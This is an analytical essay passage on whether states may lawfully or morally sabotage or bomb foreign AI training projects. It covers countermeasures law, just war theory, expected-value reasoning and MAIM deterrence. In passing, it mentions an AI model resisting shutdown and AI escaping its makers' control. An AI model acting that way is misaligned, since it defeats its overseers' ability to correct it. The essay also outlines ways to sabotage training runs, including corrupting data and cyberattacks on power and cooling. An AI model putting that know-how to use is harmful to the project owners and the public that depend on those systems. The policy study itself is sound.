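A state may take countermeasures only against a state that has already broken an obligation to it. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen wrote in Articles of War that China's AI research usually violates no American right, so the United States could not justify sabotaging China's AI training data as a countermeasure. The operation would have to be lawful in itself, which they thought possible. In their view, corrupting the data would probably not be a use of force, and a carefully designed operation might not be coercive either, depending on its intended result, where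 the data came from and how much the data mattered to the project.

Their conclusion is much easier to accept if sovereignty is not a separate rule, as Corn had argued in 2017 when he was the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command. Under the French view, any US tampering with Chinese systems would break the law, however careful it was.

If China joined a treaty limiting AI training and then exceeded the limit, that could supply the missing breach, but other members would still have to show that it injured them. Roscini doubted that the United States could show this for Iran's nuclear program. In an ordinary disarmament treaty, each state gives up weapons because the others do, so one state's cheating injures all of them. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, and Iran's cheating would not change what the United States had to do. An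 AI treaty with the same limits for everyone would avoid this difficulty, but one that let the United States and China run projects forbidden to others might not.

The members could also consent in the treaty to sabotage that falls short of a use of force. The main objections to consenting in advance concern armed force, so this clause would be easier to defend legally than one permitting bombing.

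None of this would help against the data center in Paris, since France never joined. France accepts that a state may face countermeasures if it knowingly lets others use its territory for unlawful cyber operations. But a company in Paris that is only training a model has not carried out such an operation.

Before taking countermeasures, a state must normally call on the wrongdoer to stop, and it must give notice and offer to negotiate. Notice gives the target time to strengthen its defenses. Roscini points out that the notice need not reveal what the measure will be or when it will come, and France and Britain think a state may sometimes act without notice. The measure must aim to bring the target back into compliance, and it must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. If the state was mistaken about the breach, its sabotage was unlawful.

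### Slowing, corrupting and destroying

Suppose malware repeatedly interrupts a three-month training run, so that it takes four months. The owner loses time and electricity, but the chips and saved copies of the model survive. This is very unlikely to count as a use of force. France would call it a breach of sovereignty, while Britain would ask whether it was coercive. Such sabotage is also the best candidate for a countermeasure, because the saboteur can stop as soon as the owner agrees to obey the limit.

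Corrupting the result is harder to classify. One precedent is Fast16, malware from 2005 that researchers described in April 2026. It altered the results of high-precision engineering software, and *Fast16* (Paganini, 2026) reports evidence that it came from the United States. According to Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), the possible consequences ranged from faulty research to catastrophic damage to equipment. A corrupted AI model could have a similar range of effects. An owner who sees that the model doesn't work will discard it and lose only the cost of the run, but if it seems to work, a hospital or a power company may use it, and people may die. Under Australia's test of reasonably expected effects, the saboteur could then be responsible for those deaths as well as for corrupting the model.

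Secret corruption is also hard to defend as a countermeasure, because an owner who doesn't know about the interference has no new reason to comply. And a coalition that fears losing control of AI should hesitate to make someone else's powerful model less predictable.

If the malware ruins the chips, nearly every government would compare it with a bomb. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion to replace, probably far more than the centrifuges at Natanz. Lawyers could easily call this a use of force and would have a good case for calling it an armed attack. The saboteur would need the same legal basis as for an airstrike. An American operation would be especially awkward, because it could give China a right to respond with force under the US government's own reading of the law.

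### The costs of secrecy

Others are even less likely to learn a rule from secret sabotage than from an airstrike that the attacker denies, because the target itself may not realize it was attacked. A developer whose training run keeps failing may blame its own engineers and start again. If the coalition claims responsibility, it gives up its deniability and prompts other developers to search their systems. It could tell the target's government privately about the attack, but then other governments would learn nothing from it.

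Deniability is also unreliable. Researchers took about two decades to explain Fast16, but the press named the countries behind Stuxnet within about two years of its discovery. A state that avoids blame is still legally responsible for what it did. France's position is that the victim doesn't have to publish proof before responding.

A government that finds the malware may also mistake it for preparation for war. Roscini notes that a cyberattack disabled Syrian radars and anti-aircraft batteries before Israel bombed Al Kibar in 2007. Spying and sabotage can begin with the same kind of intrusion and differ in what the software does afterward. An engineer who finds foreign code in a data center's power controls may have no way to tell whether it is meant to delay a training run or to black out the area before an air raid. A mistake is more likely if the army also uses the data center.

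Malware can also reach the wrong computers. Stuxnet spread far beyond Iran, though it did little harm to machines that lacked the equipment it targeted. NotPetya, which hit Ukraine in 2017, was much less selective, and companies around the world spent hundreds of millions of dollars recovering from it. A lawful countermeasure against one state would not excuse violating the rights of other states.

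Finally, the saboteur has to keep attacking. The New York Times reported that President Barack Obama continued the attacks on Natanz after the worm escaped, and that two newer versions hit the plant within weeks. Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports that someone cut the plant's power in April 2021, probably hoping that the sudden stop would destroy centrifuges. Natanz was still enriching uranium in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed it.

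## The ethics of preventive war

A government could believe that it ought to bomb a foreign AI project even if it accepted that bombing would be illegal and that sabotage would only delay the project. Philosophers usually discuss such beliefs in terms of just war theory, a tradition of trying to justify some wars while limiting them. Its main writers on preventive war had hostile states and terrorists in mind, whereas an AI company's engineers probably don't want to hurt anyone.

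### The conditions for a just war

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists six traditional conditions for going to war, and four of them cause most of the difficulty here. The war must have a just cause, meaning it tries to avert the right kind of injury. Whoever fights it must have the authority to do so. It must be a last resort, meaning no less harmful method would achieve the aim. And it must be proportionate, so the good it does must outweigh the harm. Most philosophers give extra weight to some harms, such as deaths the attacker intends rather than merely foresees.

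The attacker also needs a reasonable hope of success. Thomas Hurka explains in *Proportionality and Necessity* that a war without such hope causes destruction for no purpose. A raid on a data center could do the same if the owner has already sent the finished model abroad.

Proportionality is broader in ethics than in the law of armed conflict, because it also counts the people whom the raid might save from superintelligence. Of the three data centers, the sealed training site in the desert could therefore be the easiest to justify bombing morally, provided that the staff had left, even though the legal case for bombing it is the weakest.

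The tradition accepts preemption more readily than prevention because it holds that people are immune from attack until they threaten others. In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, Jeff McMahan quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that "innocent" in this tradition means "currently harmless", whether or not the person is guilty of anything. Soldiers whose country may become dangerous in five years are still harmless in this sense, unlike soldiers moving up to attack at dawn.

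Evidence also matters, since a defender can usually be surer of an imminent attack than of a distant one. Randall Dipert, in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006), thinks that rare preventive wars may be moral, depending on what the attacker can know. But evidence alone can't support a sharp line between preemption and prevention. McMahan points out elsewhere that even an attacker may repent or collapse with a kidney stone mid-attack, while some attacks that are weeks away are nearly certain.

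### When a danger becomes a threat

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), rejects merely preventive attacks, but he would let a state facing a "sufficient threat" act earlier than Webster's *Caroline* formula allows. A threat is sufficient if the enemy has shown that it intends to injure the state and is preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and if waiting would greatly increase the risk.

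Walzer's example is the Six Day War. Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, expelled the UN force there, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Gamal Abdel Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer doubts that Egypt meant to start the fighting, but he still thinks Israel was justified in striking first. One reason is that Israel relied on reservists, whom it could not keep in uniform for long, while Egypt could leave its regular army on the border indefinitely.

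An AI project might meet the condition that waiting would increase the danger more clearly than Egypt did, because its owner could soon send copies of the model anywhere. But engineers who hope to cure diseases have shown no intention to injure anyone, and Walzer argues that fear alone gives a state no right to strike. He also says that ordinary arms race preparations are not a threat unless they break a formal or tacit limit. A treaty limiting AI training would therefore make some moral difference, because a state that secretly exceeded the limit could no longer claim to be running an ordinary race. Walzer would still look for hostile intent, though, and the state might be cheating only for profit.

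In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban judges a rule about war by what would happen if most states mostly followed it. He thinks a general rule permitting prevention would allow far too many wars, especially where honest people disagree about the danger and frightened leaders judge it badly. It would also make rivals more dangerous to each other, because each would know that the other might attack on a guess and could then claim a right to attack first. Luban gives less weight to the objection that dishonest governments would exaggerate threats, because his other objections apply even when everyone acts in good faith.

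He makes an exception for rogue states, which he defines as militaristic states with an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to threaten others. His model is Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s. He considers an attack by such a state so probable that its victim may treat it as imminent even if it is years away. But in his view only the likely victim may strike. If Iraq had been building nuclear weapons in 2003, he thought, Iran or Israel might have had a case for war, but the United States would not.

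Luban also warns against adding up small risks over many years. If a country has a 10 percent chance of attacking in any year, the chance that it will attack at least once passes 80 percent in a little over 15 years. He would not call that attack imminent, because a country with such a low yearly chance of attacking probably has no present plan to do so. People who forecast an AI catastrophe "by 2045" often add up risks in the same way, including risks from systems nobody has designed yet.

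Luban's exception does not cover accidents. He argues that if states could use force against any grave danger regardless of its source, they could attack a country for emitting large amounts of greenhouse gases. A well-meaning AI project looks much more like a polluting factory than like Hitler's army. Luban also holds that only the likely victim may strike, but if AI threatens everyone, every state is a likely victim, so this rule would not restrict any of them.

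North Korea, Yudkowsky's example in 2026, might well count as a rogue state. If so, its neighbors could have a case for attacking an AI project that they expected North Korea to use as a weapon. Yudkowsky mainly fears that the system would escape its makers' control, but under Luban's rule that fear would not strengthen their case.

### Whether the people in the building may be killed

Walzer and Luban mostly discuss what states may do to each other. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan considers what the individuals being attacked have done. He thinks a person becomes liable to attack, meaning that an attack would not wrong him, if he is morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if he is not yet carrying it out.

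McMahan illustrates this with two imaginary cases. In the Paralysis Case, an illness will soon leave you helpless for a time, and an enemy has written detailed plans to kill you in the hospital. The police think you are delusional. McMahan believes you may kill the enemy now if nothing else would save you. In the Future Killer Case, a five-year-old boy has genes that give him a more than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer. Society might be justified in locking him up for life, but he has done nothing wrong, so it would treat him unjustly and owe him compensation.

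AI engineers fall between the boy and the enemy, because they are doing something that may endanger people but have no plan to hurt anyone. McMahan describes three grounds for liability to preventive attack: an earlier offense that makes an unjust attack more likely, a plan to attack, and a bare intention to attack. He suggests that Iraq would have met the first ground if it had kept forbidden weapons after the 1991 ceasefire. An illegal training run would also be an earlier offense, but it differs from Iraq's because those weapons would have pointed toward a later act of aggression, and the engineers intend none.

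McMahan discusses elsewhere a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car through bad luck and is about to hit a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver in self-defense, because the driver chose to drive knowing that cars sometimes kill people. By that reasoning, an engineer who means no harm could also be liable. But the pedestrian can see the car coming, while the coalition has only a disputed forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the engineer is not responsible for any threat.

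A sincere denial is a better excuse if it is also reasonable. An engineer who invited outside scientists to test the model has a stronger excuse than a colleague who ignored its resistance to being shut down. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could hardly say that nobody had warned them, since in May 2023 they signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They might reply that AI will bring great medical benefits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' duty to regulate AI, argues that no such aim could justify the work if it ended in human extinction. That is surely right about the outcome, but it gives an engineer little guidance on how much risk he may take beforehand.

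Responsibility also varies among the project's staff. A research director who can stop the training run bears much more of it than a technician who replaces broken parts, and a guard may know nothing about the model. McMahan says that conscripts who are unaware of their government's plans for an unjust war bear very little responsibility, so an attacker needs a much stronger reason to kill them. The problem is worse at a data center, because the director may work in another city, and a bomb would then kill mainly the people least responsible for the project.

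The coalition should therefore warn the staff and let them leave, especially since the owner could replace anyone the coalition killed. Staff who stayed would not become liable to attack because they had been warned, just as a shopkeeper doesn't become liable by staying behind the counter after a robber's warning. But the warning would greatly reduce the killing that the coalition had to justify. McMahan thought there was a very strong case for Israel's raid on Osirak, partly because he believed that nobody had died, but the raid killed eleven people.

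Even if the guard is innocent, the coalition might argue that it may kill him to save humanity. In *Pacifism and Moral Theory*, McMahan discusses a constraint that allows killing an innocent person only when this is necessary to prevent a vastly worse outcome. Extinction would be bad enough, but the coalition would still have to show that the raid was necessary to prevent it.

### The expected-value argument

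Some people would set aside the question of liability and compare expected deaths. Take again a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, or 80 million expected deaths. Suppose that a raid would only halve the risk, because rival projects would carry on, and so save 40 million lives in expectation. Suppose also that it has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war that kills two billion people, or 2 million expected deaths. These numbers are invented, and the deaths at the site are too few to affect the comparison. In expectation, the raid would save 20 times as many lives as it took, and lives saved would still equal lives lost if the chance of extinction were only one in 2,000.

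Anyone who counts future generations will get much larger figures. If extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of it is as bad as 100,000 deaths. The calculation could then justify almost any raid, but it also becomes unreliable. A raid might drive AI research into secret military sites where engineers take less care. If it removed a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction but added a two-in-a-billion risk, it would do more harm than good, and nobody can measure probabilities that finely.

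The calculation also assumes that one government acts once, on a correct estimate. Suppose instead that there are ten projects, and any of 20 governments may bomb any project it considers dangerous enough. One project carries the 1 percent risk, and all the governments recognize it. The other nine each carry a risk of one in 10,000. Bombing one of those nine would save 400,000 lives in expectation but lose 2 million, so no government should do it.

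Each of the 20 governments has a 5 percent chance of mistaking a given safer project for a dangerous one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one government misjudges a particular safer project is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. On average, governments would bomb about six of the nine safer projects. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse, because the most alarmed government in effect decides for everyone.

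With these numbers the rule still saves lives, because the one good raid outweighs the six bad ones. But if every country expected such raids, each raid would probably become more dangerous. Governments that feared one would keep their forces on alert, and some might strike first, as Luban warned. The table shows what happens if the chance that each raid starts a nuclear war rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. It also includes a dishonest government that attacks all ten projects to cripple its competitors.

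| Projects bombed | Expected lives saved, if each raid has a 1-in-1,000 chance of nuclear war | Expected lives saved, if the chance is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dangerous one | 38 million | 20 million |
| The dangerous one and, through honest errors, about six others | 29 million | −93 million |
| All ten, because one government is dishonest | 24 million | −156 million |

The raid on the dangerous project is worthwhile by itself, even at the higher risk of nuclear war. The losses come from the other raids that the same rule permits. A government that uses its own estimate of the danger to calculate only the value of its own raid will leave those losses out.

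Real governments share intelligence and read the same research, so their errors would not be independent. As a result, they would bomb fewer of the safer projects, but an ally would also be less likely to notice a mistake. The attacker also may not know how dangerous its raid is. Some of President John F. Kennedy's advisers urged him to attack Cuba in 1962. According to the Hoover Institution, his administration did not realize that Soviet commanders there had tactical nuclear weapons and discretion to use them.

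### An institution that licenses strikes

Governments could prevent many of these false alarms by requiring wider agreement before anyone strikes. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) proposes allowing preventive force only under such a system. A state that wanted to attack would first sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree to let an impartial body review the attack afterward. The attacker would face sanctions if the reviewers found that it had been wrong about the facts or had used excessive force, and the attack's opponents would face them if the reviewers found that they had been wrong instead.

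If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules. Buchanan and Keohane also suggest that the attacker place money in escrow beforehand, so that it could not refuse to pay compensation. To stop a permanent member from vetoing the review of its own attack, the Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, since procedural votes cannot be vetoed. MIRI's Article XII also provides for a review afterward, but it does not require prior approval or a deposit.

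The review would work less well for AI than for weapons. After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors could look for the weapons and report that they weren't there. After a raid on a data center, reviewers might find out whether the attacker had described its evidence honestly, but not whether the model would have killed everyone. The penalties would also be uneven, because attackers could be punished for a wrongful strike, but if states wrongly blocked a strike and humanity died out, nobody would be left to punish them.

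If the coalition of democracies authorized the bombing of a Chinese data center, China would hardly accept the decision as impartial. The coalition would do better to include some of China's friends, even if this made agreement harder to reach.

Banta (2018) criticizes Buchanan and Keohane's plan but ranks it, along with one by the political scientist Michael Doyle, among the most sophisticated proposals for preventive war based on the equal worth of all people. In his comment on Doyle's Tanner Lectures, McMahan agreed with most of Doyle's suggestions but thought Doyle had largely overlooked a moral constraint. Buchanan and Keohane's plan may have a similar gap, because a careful institution can improve the evidence for a strike, but its approval cannot make an innocent technician morally liable to be killed.

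### Mistakes that nobody survives

Luban's way of judging rules assumes that states can survive a rule's occasional failures. Britain and France waited too long to stop Hitler, but they survived to help write the UN Charter. Nobody could correct a rule after human extinction. A supporter of early strikes can argue that people learned their caution about preventive war from disasters that left survivors, so it may not suit a risk of extinction. Walzer and Luban were writing about ordinary enemies and did not need to answer this argument, but it is a serious objection to applying their rules unchanged.

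The fact that an AI disaster could be irreversible is a better argument for early measures, such as restricting chip sales or demanding inspections, than for bombing, which could also lead to a disaster that nobody could undo. Yudkowsky's TIME essay ranked preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, which makes sense if AI is nearly certain to kill everyone. At lower probabilities, the quality of the evidence for each risk matters more. The United States has used nuclear weapons in war, and it and Russia keep hundreds ready to launch within minutes, while the case for extinction by AI still rests on theory, laboratory tests and smaller incidents.

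Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of people, because it would also end human history. Someone who agrees could accept a higher chance of nuclear war to reduce the chance of extinction. How much higher depends on the value of people not yet born, which philosophers disagree about deeply. If only people alive today count, a raid that cut the chance of extinction from 1 percent to half a percent would be worth at most a 2 percent chance of a war that killed two billion.

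### What each view would require

To meet Walzer's standard, the coalition would need evidence that the project's owner meant to injure others, such as military plans to use the finished model against a neighbor's power grid. It would also have to show that the work was far enough along to make those plans dangerous and that waiting would greatly increase the risk.

Luban would allow preventive war only against a government with a record of aggression, and only by its likely victims. Extending his exception to accidents would require the same tight limits as extending the law of self-defense to them, including an independent finding about the danger. Without those limits, the rule would produce the false alarms in the table.

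McMahan would require evidence about both the model and the people inside the building. If the coalition could not get out the staff who bear less responsibility, it would have to show that the consequences of not attacking would be disastrous when considered impartially. Attacking an empty building would avoid most of this difficulty, but the coalition would still have to justify the risk of a wider war to the people who might die in it.

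Buchanan and Keohane would want the contract and the agreement to an outside review in place before any attack. For an AI project, the coalition should settle both long before it suspects anyone of breaking the limits, because negotiating them could easily take longer than the training run.

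## What makes a threat to strike believable

Even a coalition that has agreed when it would strike, and who would review the attack afterward, would much rather have the owner of a forbidden project believe the threat and stop than have to attack. The owner will consider whether the coalition is able and willing to strike, and whether the coalition would detect a violation. The owner also has to expect to be left alone after complying, since otherwise even a completely believable threat gives it no reason to stop.

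### Showing that a threat is serious

The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), thought that governments could usually show their strength more easily than their willingness to use it. The American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an invasion would have killed many of them, and Soviet leaders could expect an American president to respond to those deaths.

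Schelling also thought it easier to deter someone from starting something than to make him stop, because a person who stops visibly gives in. A limit on AI training that states announce before anyone exceeds it is therefore easier to enforce with threats than Yudkowsky's demand that North Korea shut down a finished data center.

Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot a man if he takes another step works only if he expects to be safe standing still. Recent history gives governments reason to doubt that complying will keep them safe. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has cited Libya as a reason to keep its bombs. Israel and the United States attacked Iran in both 2025 and 2026, each time when more talks were planned. A government that gave up its AI chips might also fear falling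 behind coalition members that had kept theirs.

In a 1997 article, the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for a government to show that it isn't bluffing. It can tie its hands, for example by making a public promise that would be humiliating to break. Or it can sink costs by spending money now, whatever happens later, on something a bluffer would not think worth the price. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but they also run a greater risk of war because backing down is harder. An AI coalition's most convincing sunk cost might be to close its own largest projects, since few governments would give up so much unless they feared superintelligence.

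Daryl Press argues in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders in a crisis judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests, so backing down once doesn't ruin a country's credibility, though leaders often worry that it will. Between 1958 and 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeatedly set deadlines for the Western powers to leave Berlin and let them pass. Press found that American and British officials still took his threats more seriously over those years, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing. The question isn't settled, since Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that countries that had backed down faced more challenges later. But if Press is even mostly right, a record of keeping its word on other matters wouldn't be enough to make a coalition's threats about AI believable.

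### When a strike is worth its cost

A government that weighs costs and benefits will carry out its threat if

q × d × L > C.

Here q is the chance that the site is the prohibited project, L is the loss the government expects if such a project goes ahead, and d is the share of that loss the strike would avert. C is what the government would lose by striking, including through retaliation.

Suppose a government of 340 million people thinks that a prohibited project has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. If it counts only its own citizens, L is 3.4 million expected deaths. Perhaps it ought to count everyone, but the target has to predict what the government will do. The government is 50 percent sure that it has found the right site, and it thinks a strike on the right site would avert a fifth of the danger, because the owner could rebuild or someone else could continue the work. The strike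 would then save an expected 0.5 × 0.2 × 3.4 million, or 340,000, lives.

A strike is easily worthwhile if the site is in a weak state whose retaliation would do harm equivalent to 10,000 deaths. But if the site belongs to a nuclear power, and bombing it carries a 2 percent chance of a war that kills 100 million of the attacker's citizens, the expected toll is 2 million deaths and the threat is not believable. A public promise to strike would make backing down embarrassing, but avoiding that embarrassment would not justify a net loss of a million and a half lives.

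The table rearranges the condition to show how sure the government would need to be about the site before striking. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is informative.

| Target | Cost of the strike (expected deaths) | Certainty needed if AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone | Certainty needed if the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak state | 10,000 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear power | 2 million | No certainty is enough | 29% |

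Whether a threat to strike a nuclear power is believable depends heavily on how dangerous the attacker thinks AI is. The target has to guess what the coalition's leaders privately believe, and it has probably heard them praise AI in speeches to investors. This is another reason closing their own AI projects would make the threat more believable.

The figures for the weak state are alarming for a different reason, because a frightened government would bomb it on almost no evidence. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro reached a related result in *Known Unknowns* (2014), which models preventive war between a state that can arm in secret and a rival that sees only imperfect evidence. If the rival could see everything, the threat of war would deter the state from arming, and there would be no war. When the rival can't, the state may gamble on finishing its weapons unnoticed, and the rival may attack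 without proof. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that isn't arming. The condition for a strike helps explain this, because a more effective strike has a higher d and so requires less certainty about the site. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Better intelligence would help a coalition avoid striking states that comply with the limits, and it would make the coalition's threat more believable to states that break them. Making strikes easier to carry out would also make the threat more believable to violators, but it would put compliant states at greater risk of being struck by mistake.

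### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known strategy based on such threats is MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI. Their plan does not need a treaty. They reason that a state could use superintelligence to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would fear for their survival in either case, so they would sabotage the project before it got that far.

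"Superintelligence Strategy" presents mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) partly as a description of the world today. It argues that any state that bids for AI dominance already risks sabotage, because major powers can spy on AI projects and disrupt them, and a large data center is easy to damage. It compares this to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

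"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, predicts that states would escalate in steps against a rival's AI project, starting with espionage. Next would come covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the model or hackers quietly spoil its training. If that failed, a state might openly launch cyberattacks on data centers' cooling systems or nearby power plants. Physical attacks on data centers would come after that, though the paper says these would probably be unnecessary. A desperate state might finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

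To keep this arrangement stable, the paper proposes that rivals explain the escalation ladder to one another, so that nobody mistakes the sabotage of a training run for the start of a larger war. It also proposes that states develop cyberattacks precise enough to disable a project, and stop chip smuggling so that reckless regimes can't start projects of their own. States should build data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people. They could also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help them tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

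### Objections to MAIM and the replies

Three researchers at RAND, an American research institute, soon published a critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr later restated its main points in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either could know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, particularly since there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. And a state that expected an attack might race faster, hoping that superintelligence would protect it. Each side would then watch the other with growing paranoia, which could lead to what the RAND researchers called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

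The number of targets matters less if only a few sites can train the most advanced models. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that compute is still very centralized and fairly easy to sabotage. But this could change quickly if owners started to expect attacks.

MAIM's lack of a clear threshold is a more serious problem. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that mutual assured destruction has the clear red line it relies on, because everyone knows when a nuclear attack has happened. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* makes a similar criticism. It defines deterrence as a clearly communicated red line backed by a credible commitment to impose consequences on whoever crosses it, and finds that MAIM in its present form doesn't meet that definition. Mazarr adds that the Cold War comparison is backward. The superpowers deterred each other because neither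 could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM needs each side to be able to strike first successfully.

Hendrycks stood by the idea in a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). The paper argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. If this is right, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone approves, and it would be better to prepare rules for it.

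Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected two answers to the problem of the missing threshold. One is that ambiguous threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. The other is that a state could show where its limits are by starting with small acts of sabotage and leaving time to negotiate. Both answers have some merit, but NATO can track a jet on radar, while a training run may be nearly invisible. The run may also last only three months, which leaves little time to escalate slowly.

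Delaney broke the argument for MAIM into three premises and put a rough probability on each, using China as the state making the threat:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
- If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

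Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM will work as its supporters predict. They are one researcher's guesses, but they are useful for seeing where a threat could fail. The premise he is surest of could fail if Chinese leaders doubt that today's methods lead to superintelligence, because they won't risk a war to prevent something they don't see as a great danger. Delaney notes that many influential people in China have this doubt, and Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition with no sudden moment of defeat.

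Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep pace in AI, and make their societies and data centers harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026), by two of his colleagues, similarly proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Greater resilience could make a war between the two countries less likely, but it would also weaken any coalition that wanted to enforce limits, because a strike on a resilient industry averts less of the danger. Delaney points out that anyone who prefers MAIM to an unrestrained race should want nearly the reverse, with data centers in remote places and security loose enough for rivals to see in.

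### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Barack Obama said that his red line would be "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". The wording left room for small attacks. In June 2013 his administration concluded that Syria had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times, killing 100 to 150 people. The administration responded by promising more help to the rebels.

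On August 21 a far larger sarin attack hit Ghouta, near Damascus, and killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. Nobody doubted that the United States could bomb Syria, but people soon questioned whether it would. Britain's Parliament voted against taking part. Obama then asked Congress for approval, which it seemed likely to refuse. In September, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. President Assad agreed, and by the following June Syria had shipped out the roughly 1,300 tons it had declared.

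Obama's threat to strike Syria led to the removal of more chemical weapons than an air raid could have destroyed, even though the threat was doubtful and many people remember it as a red line he failed to enforce. It worked partly because complying required little of Assad, who could stay in power and go on fighting with ordinary weapons. A government that expected superintelligence to decide its place in the world would give up much more by complying with limits on AI.

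Syria's compliance was also incomplete. In April 2017 its air force killed more than 80 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun, and President Trump ordered a strike on a Syrian air base with 59 cruise missiles. The United States, Britain and France struck again a year later after another chemical attack. A state that can hide some of its sarin from inspectors inside the country could probably hide some chips too.

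Critics have argued that Obama's retreat encouraged Russia to seize Crimea in 2014. Press's theory suggests a simpler explanation, that Ukraine mattered much more to Russia than to the United States, which had no treaty obligation to defend it.

### Iran's threats against data centers in the Gulf

In late 2026, Iran threatened to attack data centers, though for reasons unrelated to limiting AI. On October 11, Associated Press' *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026) reported a warning from Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, that Iran would attack such sites across the region if intense fighting resumed. Later that month, Reuters' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026) cited two security officials who said that Iran had detailed plans to attack undersea cables. They did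 not explain how Iran would do so, but one said that it would try to prevent repairs, and one warned that there would be "no more red lines" if Iran were attacked.

Rezaei repeated the threat to CNN in late November. He promised the "greatest economic crisis of the century" if the United States struck again (quoted in Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

The modest version of this threat is easy to believe after the attacks on Amazon's sites in March. The grand version is harder to believe because, as Stephen N R (2026) notes in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, Gulf states have shown they can intercept Iranian attacks, much of the American AI industry is elsewhere, and Rezaei offered no evidence for his prediction. The threat to the cables is also smaller than it sounds, because less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through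 the Strait of Hormuz, according to an analyst who spoke to Reuters. Iran might be reluctant to carry out even the modest threat because it would anger its neighbors, though a country under a naval blockade has less to lose.

Iran's trigger is much easier to observe than an AI limit, because American bombing of Iran would be obvious to everyone. But Iranian officials have described the trigger in different ways. Rezaei spoke in October of intense fighting, and a Revolutionary Guard official spoke of attacks on Iranian infrastructure, so it is unclear whether a limited raid on a missile base would count.

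The Emirates could not make themselves safe by complying, since Washington decides whether to bomb Iran. They have reportedly chosen to protect themselves instead. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) cites six people who said the government was revising its plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Four of them expected the campus to become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, underground construction, and space inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said that work was progressing as planned.

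This report appeared on September 11, before the threats of October and November, so they can't have caused the revision. Iran's armed forces had released a video in April with a map of the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", but Reuters' sources said the review began soon after Iran started firing at its neighbors. The Emirates seem to have responded mainly because Iran had shown it could hit such buildings.

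The owner of an AI project could believe a coalition's threat to strike and respond by moving the chips into a mountain instead of shutting the project down. The coalition would then have more sites to find and less to gain from hitting any one of them. To avoid prompting owners to hide their chips, it would need to control the chip supply before making threats.

### Which AI limit other states could see

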